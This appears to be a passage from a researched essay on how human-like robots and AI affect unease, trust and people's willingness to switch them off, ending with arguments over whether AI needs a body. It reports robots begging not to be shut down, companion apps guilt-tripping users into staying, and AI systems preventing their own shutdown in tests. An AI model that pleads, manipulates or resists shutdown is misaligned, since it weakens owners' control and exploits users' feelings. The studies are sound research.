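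An AI's own words can have a similar effect to descriptions of its feelings. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 Korean students chat with a scripted AI counsellor, pictured as either a woman or a faceless device. The counsellor gave facts, retold someone else's painful experience, or claimed to have lived through the experience and been hurt by it. With the woman's photograph, ratings generally rose as the counsellor revealed more. With the device, feelings of closeness rose from 3.25 out of 7 when it gave facts to 4.21 when it retold someone else's experience, but fell when it claimed the experience was its own.

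This looks like a mismatch between a machine's appearance and its talk, but the evidence is fragile. Jang and colleagues didn't measure eeriness. They also excluded 21 participants for suspicious responses, all from the group that produced the peak, in which the device retold someone else's story.

These results matter for the proposal to give AI a human-like life. Its supporters could avoid silicone skin and follow Mori's advice to aim for the first peak, with a likeable design that nobody would mistake for a person. That might prevent the unease caused by a nearly human face. But the Delta-Cray had no face, and people found it unnerving because it was supposed to feel hunger and fear. A machine with its own needs and vulnerability would closely resemble it in this respect, so part of the creepiness may come from the idea itself and remain whatever the machine looks like.

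### Creepiness and uncertain threats

The psychologists Francis McAndrew and Sara Koehnke proposed in 2016 that creepiness is the anxiety people feel when they can't tell whether there is anything to fear. That anxiety would keep someone alert while they find out. A mugger with a knife is frightening but not usually creepy, because he is clearly dangerous, whereas a stranger who stands slightly too close and smiles at the wrong moments is creepy because he might be dangerous or just awkward.

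Diel and colleagues mention the same idea for almost-human figures, which may seem threatening because they are ambiguous. This idea fits two scenes in Mori's essay. In one, a hand that seems alive turns out to be artificial. In the other, a craftsman is looking for something among the mannequins in his workshop at night when they start to move.

McAndrew and Koehnke asked more than 1,300 people in an online survey what they found creepy. Clowns ranked as the creepiest occupation on the list, with taxidermists close behind. Neither occupation is known for being dangerous, which shows how loosely the feeling is connected to harm. However, survey answers like these can't show that ambiguity causes the feeling.

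If this account is right, people feel uneasy mostly because they lack information. A table saw can cut off a finger, but it isn't creepy, because nothing about it is ambiguous.

### From "creepy" to "dangerous"

People who go from "this robot is creepy" to "this robot is dangerous" need something like the following argument:

1. Unease tracks threat, so people feel it more around dangerous things than around safe ones.
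2. The features of a robot that cause unease are also the ones that cause harm, or at least usually come with them.
3. So a creepy robot is probably more dangerous than one that isn't creepy.

Mori offers some support for the first step. He thought eeriness was probably an instinct that protects people from nearby dangers, such as corpses and members of other species. In experiments, ratings of eeriness do correlate with ratings of threat, but this only shows that the figures feel threatening, which nobody disputes. An instinct that helped people avoid infection from corpses may not help them judge whether a robot is dangerous, because a robot can look pale without being contagious.

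There is a simple way to express how well unease would have to work. Suppose that one household robot in ten is dangerous, and that 60% of dangerous robots and 50% of safe ones give people the creeps. Then learning that a robot is creepy raises the chance that it is dangerous from 10% to only about 12%:

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.12

To raise it to 50%, dangerous robots would have to be nine times as likely as safe ones to cause unease. These percentages are made up, and no measured ones seem to exist. But a reaction that forms in 50 milliseconds can hardly depend on the robot's software, its emergency stop or who is operating it, because nobody can learn any of that so quickly.

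Unease also leads people to misjudge others cruelly. The person wearing the prosthetic hand in Mori's example is no more dangerous than anyone else, and the man in the questionnaire who couldn't feel pain or pleasure had done nothing wrong.

Unease about a robot sometimes reflects a real risk. In two experiments with 335 and 536 participants, *Mind Reading Machines* (2024) found that people considered robots that could detect thoughts eerier than robots that could detect emotions. A machine that could read thoughts would be a serious threat to privacy. But the participants had read a description of what the robots could do, which gave them much more relevant information than a glimpse of a robot's rubbery cheek would.

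The second step is weaker, because a robot can be creepy without being dangerous. An android bolted to a chair in a museum lobby might have waxy skin, eyes that don't quite follow visitors, and only one working motor, which makes it nod. Visitors would hate it, and it might give a child nightmares, but it couldn't hit anyone, fall on anyone or carry out a bad plan.

Everyone might like a home robot with a round white head, two large dots for eyes and a cheerful voice. But if it also has strong arms and a planner that might, like some of those Alt tested, leave a can of compressed air on a hot hob, it could hurt someone on its first day. A designer can change the skin, eyes and timing that make the android eerie independently of the strength and judgement that make the home robot dangerous.

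Designers who worry about sales have good reason to make a robot less creepy, but this can make it more dangerous by bringing people closer to it. Suppose the maker of a 90 kg humanoid replaces its unsettling face with a cartoon one and changes nothing else. The robot is 1.7 metres tall and will still fall if it loses power, so it can land on anyone standing within about that distance. Someone who found the old face creepy and stayed two metres away was out of reach, but someone who now comes over to pat it on the head could be hit. People may also trust a likeable robot more than its record deserves.

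It is hard to say how often this happens. In experiments, people avoid uncanny figures and look at them for less time, but MacDorman notes that researchers know much less about the effects of the uncanny valley than about its causes. In one of his experiments, participants found a computer-animated doctor eerier than a real actor in the same role but enjoyed the animated version more. Keeping robots ugly for safety wouldn't make sense either, because it would frighten people in care homes and keep them away from harmless machines too. A marked boundary on the floor, or a light that comes on when the arms have power, gives people a better reason to step back.

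A more careful defender of unease could drop the claim about injury and argue that people sense a real mismatch between how an android looks and what it is. On this view, a human face suggests someone who feels, understands and will wince if you are hurt. If the android does none of this, its face is misleading, and people are right to be bothered by it. This is a good reply, and the evidence that mismatch is a cause of unease gives it some support.

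But people react mostly to mismatches between visible features, such as skin and movement. They can't see a mismatch between a robot's face and its program. The round-headed home robot has a large mismatch of this kind, because its cheerful face suggests a competence its planner lacks, but it causes no unease. An android indistinguishable from a person would be the most misleading of all, and on Mori's graph it would sit near the top of the second peak, where the eerie feeling is gone.

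## How human-like robots affect trust and the willingness to switch them off

Even when people don't find a robot eerie, they may follow it down the wrong corridor, do it a favour they would refuse a stranger, or leave it running when they ought to switch it off. Two properties that people often confuse could explain this. Physical presence means the robot is in the same room as the person rather than on a screen. Human likeness means it looks or behaves like a human. A robot can have one without much of the other, as with an android on a video call or a factory arm bolted to a desk. A talking humanoid in a kitchen has both, so comparing it with a chatbot can't show which of the two matters.

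### Being in the room

To study presence, researchers show some people a robot in person and others the same robot on a screen. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments that compared physically present robots, robots on video and animated characters. Robots were more persuasive, and people viewed them more favourably, when they were in the room. People responded to a robot on a screen in much the same way as to an animated character, so the benefit seemed to come from the robot's presence in the room rather than from its having a body.

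A robot's physical presence may matter most when it asks for something strange. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues had people move books for a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to obey its request to put books in the rubbish bin when it was in the room.

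Li mostly counted how many results pointed each way, and reviews that pool the numbers find weaker effects. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports average correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with presence was about 0.01 for how human the robot seemed, 0.12 for the sense of dealing with a real social partner, and 0.19 for engagement. None differed reliably from zero. Presence may still matter, because each average rests on only nine to eleven studies with conflicting results, and for the last two the margin of error extends to about 0.4, which would be a substantial effect.

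The preprint *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* gives a more precise estimate for people's acceptance of robots, which includes trust. Across 30 studies with 1,944 participants, the average correlation between a robot's physical presence and acceptance was 0.07, with an upper limit of 0.16. Even at that limit, presence would explain less than 3% of the variation in acceptance (0.16² ≈ 0.026).

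These results may be compatible, because most of the pooled studies used questionnaires, whereas putting a book in the bin is an action. Esterwood and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which presence affected what researchers observed directly but not what people reported, although their own figures for engagement don't confirm it. Perhaps a robot's presence barely changes people's opinion of it but makes its requests more awkward to refuse.

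### Looking and acting human

The broadest evidence on human likeness comes from a 2021 meta-analysis by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch. They pooled 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants, in which researchers made robots more human-like through features such as faces, names, voices or gestures. The overall effect on people's responses was positive and medium-sized, or about half a standard deviation by the usual convention.

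Human-like features did not reliably make people feel safer, feel more empathy or perform a task better. They helped consistently in social settings but not in other kinds of work, so a company that puts a face on a warehouse robot can't count on workers trusting it more. Most of the studies measured how people perceived a robot, not whether they would obey it.

### Following a faulty robot

The best-known experiment on obeying a robot used one that hardly looked human. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Its only human-like parts were white arms for pointing. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports how 42 volunteers, mostly students, responded to the robot without knowing what the study was about.

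A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which led each volunteer to a meeting room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice. While the volunteer completed a survey with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way the volunteer had come in.

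In the main comparison, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost. The researchers tried more obvious failures with other volunteers, telling some that the robot had broken down. When it pointed others towards a dark room blocked by furniture, people began to question it, but some still obeyed.

These results contradict the same laboratory's earlier work. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) report that people in past experiments lost much of their trust in a robot after it made one mistake. In a simulated evacuation with 319 participants, an apology or a promise to do better could restore that trust, but only if the robot offered it when next asking people to trust it. Georgia Tech's explanation is that people under time pressure may treat a robot as an authority figure.

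That explanation is plausible, but there are others. Getting lost on the way to a meeting isn't strong evidence that a robot can't find the fire exits. The volunteers were also visitors to the building, and may have assumed that a robot labelled as an emergency guide was there for a reason. The experiment compared a reliable robot with an unreliable one and didn't test an illuminated arrow, so it can't show that people would trust a sign less.

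The experiment's setting is a bigger problem than its small sample. If all 26 people in a sample follow a robot, the true share in the same situation is probably at least 89%, but the share in a real fire is unknown. Wagner warns in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that researchers can't assume laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies. He knew of only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot outside his own group's research, in which about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. The two set-ups were too different for this to count as a failed replication, but it casts some doubt on universal obedience as a general rule.

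### Dull and improper orders

In a 2013 experiment, Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba asked people to rename computer files by hand, in ever larger batches, for up to 80 minutes. Participants knew they could stop whenever they liked, but if they tried, the experimenter urged them to continue. Of the 14 people with a human experimenter, 12 kept going to the end, compared with 6 of the 13 with Nao, a humanoid robot about the size of a toddler.

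A small plastic robot got nearly half of its group to spend over an hour on pointless work, though it had less authority than a person. Some of that authority probably came from the researchers, because the participants had signed up for a university study and could reasonably assume that researchers had put the robot there.

In 2017, Serena Booth and colleagues tested whether people outside the laboratory would grant a robot's improper request. They parked a wheeled robot with no human features outside a locked student residence at Harvard University and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 lone passers-by did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. The researchers then presented the robot as a delivery robot for an invented food company, and 16 of 21 lone passers-by let it in. Eight people thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and seven of them still let it in.

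Giving the robot a plausible job raised compliance from 19% to 76%, even though its shape stayed the same. The sample was small, and students may be unusually relaxed about robots. Still, the experiment suggests that a burglar or a software agent trying to get a robot into a building would do better to have it carry a parcel than to give it a human-like face.

### Switching off a robot that objects

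People also have to be willing to press the off switch. Some AI systems have prevented their own shutdown in tests, but a robot wouldn't need to disable anything if it could persuade its owner not to switch it off.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play a colour-guessing game with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable cat-like face. The robot gave either good or bad advice, and was either polite or pushy. Participants had read before the game that switching iCat off would erase its memory and personality for ever. After eight minutes, the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off. The robot immediately began to beg, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

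All 38 participants included in the results switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when the robot had been clever and polite, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither.

| iCat's behaviour in the game | Average time to switch it off |
|---|---|
| Good advice, polite | 34.5 seconds |
| Bad advice, polite | 17.7 seconds |
| Good advice, pushy | 15.3 seconds |
| Bad advice, pushy | 11.8 seconds |

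Each average comes from only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results. The measured delay also included the time the robot spent pleading, so part of it may have been politeness towards a pleasant speaker. Because iCat begged in every version, the experiment can't show whether begging had any effect.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with the robot Nao, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice over the loudspeakers then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao begged half of them not to and said it was afraid.

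When the robot Nao objected to being switched off, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it said nothing. Those who switched it off despite the objection hesitated for an average of 10 seconds after it finished speaking, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who heard no objection.

A friendly manner made no reliable difference to whether people switched the robot off. Nao told some participants jokes and stories about itself and was businesslike with others. People hesitated longest when the businesslike version suddenly begged not to be switched off, and Horstmann and colleagues suspect that the contrast confused them. People who had met the friendly version liked it more and, as a result, felt more stress afterwards.

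The experiment is good evidence that a plea can work, but weaker evidence about how often it would work when something is at stake. With 43 people, the true share who would give in could be from about 19% to 45%. Participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and the wording presented it as a free choice. Some said they felt sorry for Nao or respected its wishes, but others were curious about what it would do next or worried about breaking it. A safety recall would give owners of home robots a reason to act, which the participants didn't have, but if 30% still ignored a recall of 10,000 robots, 3,000 dangerous machines would stay on. A more useful experiment would have the robot plead while it was visibly damaging something.

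Attitudes also seem to matter. In a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues, people with a positive view of robots were more likely to grant a robot's request not to be turned off. Horstmann and colleagues describe a strong counterexample from earlier work, a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which a robot replaced the person receiving electric shocks. All the participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's corresponding experiment with a human victim. They felt uncomfortable and sorry for the robot but continued anyway, which suggests that sympathy for a machine does little to stop people when someone in charge insists.

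Shutting down a robot can be unpleasant even if it doesn't look human or plead. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws in front of an industrial arm that leaned and nodded as if it were interested. When a student pressed the off button, either all the motors cut out at once, as is normal, or the arm first folded slowly inwards. Every student described the shutdown in human terms. After the normal shutdown, most said, in effect, that the robot had died, while after the slow one, most said that it had gone to sleep. The students also found the arm that folded more likeable and intelligent.

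The earlier gestures encouraged this, so the result may not apply to a robot arm that only welds. But it suggests that people may hesitate less to press a button that seems to put a robot to sleep, which would be an easy improvement to make. The change would suit the ordinary off switch better than the emergency stop.

### Attachment

The students had spent about two minutes with the arm, but owners live with their robots for years, and some become attached even to machines with no face. Researchers interviewed owners of Roomba vacuum cleaners and found some who tidied up for the robot on certain days to give it a break. Oberlender and Erel describe research on robot repairs in which owners spoke of "treatment" and "hospitalization", and companies offered funerals for robots they couldn't fix.

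Public reactions can be as strong. HitchBOT, a talking robot that couldn't move by itself, hitchhiked across several countries until vandals destroyed it. People wrote that someone had "murdered" it. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a review that begins with this case, also raises the question of whether contact with robots could strengthen people's empathy for one another. If it could, training owners to feel nothing for their machines might prevent that benefit.

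People can become attached to a robot without having any say in whether it stays on. This happened with Moxie, an $800 children's robot that used an LLM to converse. Its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in late 2024 and announced that the robots, though undamaged, would stop working because they depended on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to children who regarded Moxie as a friend.

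Strong attachment to a robot gives the company that makes it power over customers, too. The company could charge more for the subscription, or program the robot to act upset when a child prefers to play outside. Attachment could also make owners slow to report a fault if they expect the company to take the robot away.

### Influence without a face

People can become attached to an AI and resist its being switched off even when it has no face or body. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. So many users protested, some of them describing the loss of a friend or partner, that the company restored the old model to paying customers within days. By contrast, most of the students in the Nao study switched the robot off.

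Pleading also works in text. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular companion apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with an emotional tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments, people kept talking up to 14 times as much after these replies as after an ordinary farewell. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, much like the participants who left Nao on to see what would happen.

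The clearest control case for persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 LLMs by text. The models changed people's opinions, and some were more persuasive largely because they supplied more factual-sounding information. The most persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and others reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI could beat skilled human persuaders.

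An AI therefore doesn't need a human appearance to strongly influence people's opinions, though one could still add to its influence. Text persuades people who are willing to read and reply, whereas a robot can approach someone who isn't interested and stand there until they respond. No one seems to have measured how much a face or a body adds when the same current model argues the same case. We would learn more from that comparison than from another study with a scripted Nao robot.

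### Concern for the wrong machines

If a robot could feel, reluctance to switch it off might be justified. Philosophers say that something has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, as a dog's do. Nobody knows how to test an AI for moral status, so people judge by appearances, which can lead them to see it in a robot that lacks it or miss it in one that has it.

People may feel concern for an android that doesn't merit it. In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, an android with a moving rubber face and partly scripted conversation. This was a publicity stunt, but mistaking a human-like machine for a being with feelings could do harm. A firefighter might go back into a burning house for a crying android that has no inner life. Someone might leave a malfunctioning robot on because turning it off felt cruel, or spend money on its care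 that a relative needed.

People may fail to show concern for a system without a face, even when it merits concern. If a program in a data centre could suffer, people would see no physical sign of it, and closing a browser tab would feel the same as it does now. The scale of the suffering could also be far greater than with robots, because one model can run in thousands of copies at a time. Whether an AI with needs of its own could suffer is a separate question, and people's sympathy would not be a reliable way to answer it.

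AI systems without a face can attract concern too. When Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans about ChatGPT, 67% thought it might have some degree of conscious experience. An LLM's fluent talk about feelings is weak evidence that it has them, since it learns to talk that way from people who do. A system that could feel but had no language would be the easiest to overlook.

### Proposals for honest design

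In 2010, a group of experts convened by two British research councils, the EPSRC and the AHRC, drew up five principles for robotics. The fourth is that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The group accepted that an illusion of feeling can be pleasant, as with a robotic pet for someone who can't keep a real one, but said the owner should always be able to find out what is behind it.

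Knowing that a robot is a machine may not be enough to prevent an emotional response to it. The students who said that the industrial arm had died knew that it was an arm. A label on a companion robot would correct a false belief about what it is, but might do little to reduce the guilt people feel when it begs.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, published in *The Atlantic* in 2023. He argued that AI that passes for human damages trust as much as counterfeit money does, and that making it or passing it on should be a serious crime. People can't argue, trade or vote sensibly if they can't tell whom they are dealing with. He suggested compulsory watermarks that phones and computers would detect, like the hidden patterns that stop photocopiers from copying banknotes.

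One objection is that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Another is that disclosure may not weaken the influence that Dennett feared. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by AI. Labels convinced nearly everyone that the author was an AI, but the labelled messages were just as persuasive as the unlabelled ones. Disclosure can still protect people from scams that depend on impersonation, such as a call from a machine that pretends to be a grandson who needs bail money.

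Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Jeff Sebo propose in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025) that an AI system should provoke emotional reactions that suit its actual capacities and moral status. Under this policy, designers shouldn't make a robot that feels nothing act distressed when someone tries to switch it off, or make one that can suffer look like an ordinary piece of equipment.

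The three proposals would give different verdicts on the same designs.

| Design | British principles | Dennett | Schwitzgebel and Sebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfeeling android that openly says it is a robot | Allowed, unless it exploits vulnerable users | Allowed | Not allowed if it still attracts the concern due to a person |
| Unfeeling voice program that passes for a human caller | Outside their scope, because it isn't a robot | Banned | Not allowed |
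| Unfeeling cartoon robot that begs to stay on | Not allowed if it exploits vulnerable users | Allowed, since nobody takes it for a person | Not allowed |
| Sentient program in a plain metal box | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

Only Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy deals with both kinds of mistake, but it requires the most knowledge. Designers can't match a robot's appearance to its moral status while experts disagree about whether any AI has one. In earlier work, Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza proposed avoiding this problem by not building systems whose moral status is unclear, but companies are unlikely to hold back for that reason. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy is easier to apply to today's robots, because a scripted plea like Nao's is no evidence of fear, and designers lose nothing by leaving it out.

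China has gone furthest in turning such ideas into law, with rules on human-like AI interaction services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and engage people emotionally through text, images, sound or video. This definition is based on behaviour rather than appearance, so a companion robot that chats with its owner would probably fall under it, but a silent android in a shop window would not. The draft required providers to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI, and to remind users to take a break after more than two hours of continuous use. It also required emotional companions to offer an easy way to exit and forbade them to obstruct users who want to leave, which would seem to prohibit a robot from begging not to be switched off.

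## Whether an AI needs a body to understand harm

When the robot Nao begged people not to switch it off, it had presumably never felt fear. Some people think this kind of ignorance makes AI dangerous as well as insincere. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Much of what people value has to do with their bodies. They want to avoid pain, hunger and death, and they want the touch of people they love.
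2. People learn what these things are by having a body.
3. A mind without a body can't learn what they are, or at least not fully.
4. So a mind without a body doesn't understand what it is supposed to protect.

People disagree about whether an AI could learn about pain and hunger without a body that feels them, and whether what it learned would be good enough to keep people safe.

### Words that only lead to other words

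In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, rather than only to the people who read its output. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who looks up the word for "burn" finds characters she can't read, and when she looks those up, she finds more characters. After a year she may know which characters tend to go together, but she still doesn't know that the first word refers to burning.

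Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols directly to what the senses deliver. Other symbols can then be defined in terms of those. A child who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen one. So a mind needs to learn some words from direct experience, but not all of them. People who think AI needs a body would include "pain" and "hunger" among the words that have to be learned this way.

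Harnad was writing about an older kind of AI that applied explicit rules to symbols. LLMs represent words as vectors, long lists of numbers learned from how people use the words, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) considers how his problem applies to them. An LLM also has far more information than a dictionary provides, because its training text includes millions of descriptions of people burning themselves, what the blister looked like, what they shouted and how they treated the burn. Some of this knowledge is surprisingly physical. In *From text to motion*, GPT-4 controlled a humanoid called Alter3 and made it act out scenes such as taking a selfie, without additional training in movement.

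### The proposal for internal embodiment

Kadambi and colleagues make the most detailed recent case that AI lacks something bodily. The group includes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who has also proposed building vulnerable machines, and a researcher at Google DeepMind. Their preprint appeared in October 2025, and the journal *Neuron* published a version on 1 April 2026 (McNulty, 2026, *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*).

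They distinguish internal embodiment, which involves lasting states comparable to fatigue or need, from external embodiment, which involves perceiving the world, planning and acting in it. They say nearly all AI research on embodiment has dealt with the external kind.

Kadambi and colleagues give the example of a dinner guest who asks, "Where is the salt?" The person next to the salt works out that this is a request, senses where their own hand is, predicts how the reach will feel and passes the salt. Kadambi and colleagues argue that people depend on this kind of bodily prediction to understand even a simple sentence, and that bodily feelings also affect what people remember and whom they sympathise with. In current models, by contrast, information flows mostly one way, from the input to the answer, with no lasting internal state to regulate it.

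The preprint proposes adding internal variables such as energy, thermal stress and arousal. These would rise and fall, changing what the system found rewarding. A robot with overheating motors, for example, might get more reward from resting than from finishing the laundry. The *Neuron* version seems to emphasize different signals. According to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, these would track states such as uncertainty, processing load and confidence, and wouldn't need to copy human biology.

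This is a big change, because a program in a data centre has a processing load and can be more or less sure of its answer, so it could have this form of internal embodiment with no body at all. It is also less clear what these variables would teach it about people. Knowing that it is running at 80% of capacity probably wouldn't help a system understand a tired person, though knowing that it is tired might.

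Kadambi and colleagues suggest three kinds of test:

- **Looking after itself.** The system has an energy level or temperature that changes, and sometimes a stressor such as simulated pain. It has to choose when to rest or look for food, even if that interferes with its task.
- **Helping others.** Several agents share an environment in which one agent's internal state affects another's. The researchers watch whether an agent helps or shares resources when another is in distress.
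- **Monitoring itself.** The system has to report on its own internal state. Criticising its previous answer doesn't count, because it can do that just by rereading the text.

These are proposals without results. Only the test of helping deals directly with harm to others, and a system could look after itself very well while ignoring everyone around it.

Marco Iacoboni, a senior author, told UCLA Health that without internal costs an AI has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently. He may be right that a lasting signal of uncertainty would help, since a robot that detects its own confusion can stop and ask. But developers already penalise overconfident answers and harmful compliance during training, which affects how a model behaves afterwards. An experiment could settle whether internal variables would work better than more training of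 this kind, but nobody seems to have run one.

### The person made of dots

Kadambi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a point-light display, a picture with only a dozen or so dots at the joints of a human body. People see a person in it almost at once, but Gemini 2.0 identified it as a constellation. Other versions of Gemini did much better, but when the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all misidentified it.

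This demonstration used a single still picture, and the preprint names only five models, four of them versions of Gemini. Some of the same researchers ran a proper test with moving figures in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025). They gave six models 228 clips of people doing things such as dancing, mopping and shaking hands, and asked them to pick the right description from three. The models averaged 38% on clips of one person and 35% on clips of two, when guessing would give 33%. Two human raters got about 93%. However, the models received only eight small consecutive frames from each clip, which is about a quarter of a second of movement at 30 frames a second.

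Newer models still fail, even with more frames. To design a puzzle that would keep bots off websites, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, made three-second videos in which moving dots form text, a rotating object or a person doing something. The dots moved against either a background of other moving dots or an empty one. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with six possible answers to each question. The table gives the best score by any model that received 30 frames per video.

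| What the dots show | Best model, moving background | Best model, empty background | People, either background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 21.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotating object | 24.5% | 78.5% | 100% |
| Human action | 23.0% | 33.2% | 99–100% |

Guessing would give 16.7%. With a moving background, the models did about as badly on text and objects as on people. Reading four letters doesn't require a body, so this part of the failure must have another cause, most likely that the models are poor at combining information across frames. Other tests support this. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that eight models identified the direction of a camera's movement 14 to 24% of the time, compared with 98% for people. Leading models also struggle with still pictures unrelated to bodies. The best one counted stacked blocks correctly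 only 20.5% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

With an empty background, though, human actions were much harder for the models than text or objects. Kadambi and colleagues would predict this, because they think people have a built-in model of the skeleton that fills in the missing limbs, and that AI models lack one. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* that over 90% of the 53 models they tested failed to draw even a basic human figure in dots.

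But an AI may lack a model of the skeleton for reasons other than lacking a body. Specialised neural networks without bodies can name dozens of everyday actions from the changing positions of a person's joints, often with over 90% accuracy. Their task is easier because the data labels each joint, but their results suggest that an AI could learn much of this model with the right training.

Experience also doesn't easily explain what babies can do. UCLA Health attributes people's success with these displays to a lifetime of bodily experience, but it also says that even newborns, who lack that experience, recognise them. In a 2008 study by Francesca Simion and colleagues, two-day-old babies preferred dots that moved like a walking hen to dots that moved at random. The babies had never walked and had presumably never seen a hen, so at least part of this ability seems to come from evolution.

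The point-light tests are mainly evidence about perception, which can matter a great deal to the safety of a machine that moves. A jogger at night with reflective strips on her wrists and ankles is more or less a point-light display, and the models in the test of camera motion also tended to miss a vehicle changing lanes. A car or robot can reduce this risk with radar, depth sensors and a separate program for detecting people. The point-light tests provide no evidence about whether a model would resist manipulation or care about the jogger, and a model could learn to recognise every figure in them without becoming kinder.

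### Values that bodies have and people don't mention

Alignment researchers usually try to infer what people want from what they say and choose. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2022 that this leaves out most of the human body, which regulates blood sugar, fights off tumours and sustains pregnancies without the person knowing how. He regards these processes as values of a kind, since they steer the body towards some states and away from others.

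His simplest example is a person whose brain wants more donuts but whose body, which evolved to stay alive for a long time, would do better on leafy greens. An AI that only followed the person's choices would keep ordering donuts. In a more serious example, a teenager with anorexia says she shouldn't eat today, even though her heart is close to failing.

It is debatable whether these processes count as values. A thermostat also steers towards a certain temperature, but people have no obligations to it. The conflict over the donuts isn't clearly between brain and body either, because the craving for sugar also evolved and depends partly on hormones from the gut. People also reject some of the body's evolved goals. Contraception frustrates reproduction, one of the most important of these goals, and few people would want an AI to oppose it for the body's sake. Miller accepts that the brain's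 preferences should sometimes take priority, for example when someone with a terminal illness wants to stop treatment. It seems more sensible to treat the body's needs as evidence about what people would want if they were better informed.

Miller has identified a real gap even on this weaker reading. He imagines a woman practising jujitsu with a robot. She tells it to come at her as hard as it can, and the robot has to understand that she doesn't mean it. It also has to know how much force her elbow can take in an arm lock, which she probably couldn't tell it.

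To do this, the robot needs knowledge of anatomy, injury records and good force sensors. It doesn't need an elbow that hurts, just as an obstetrician with training and a scanner doesn't need to have been pregnant. Miller's own remedies are detailed biological knowledge and medical sensors, so his argument is about what an AI should know about human bodies and isn't a reason to give it one.

### Learning without the experience

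The philosopher Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think but have never had any senses. One of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, is an imaginary character named Zoe who has no sensory experience but can do mathematics. On Chalmers's view, her thoughts can get their content from how they connect to one another in reasoning, and can still be true or false of the world. If pure thinkers are possible, an LLM's lack of senses doesn't by itself prove that it understands nothing.

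This is a good answer to the claim that understanding without senses is impossible in principle. It is less useful for deciding whether an AI could understand harm, because mathematics is the easiest case. Zoe can know that seven is prime without nerve endings, but it is much less obvious that she could know what is bad about a burn.

People who are blind from birth are a more practical test, since they learn words for things they have never seen. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli. When they asked her at the age of three to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. When they told her she could touch a table but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they said she could look at it, she explored it with her hands. She had worked out that looking means using whatever sense one has to find out about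 something. In a 2019 study by Marina Bedny and colleagues, adults blind from birth judged the similarity of verbs such as "sparkle", "glow" and "peer" much as sighted adults did. They must have learned these distinctions largely from how other people talk.

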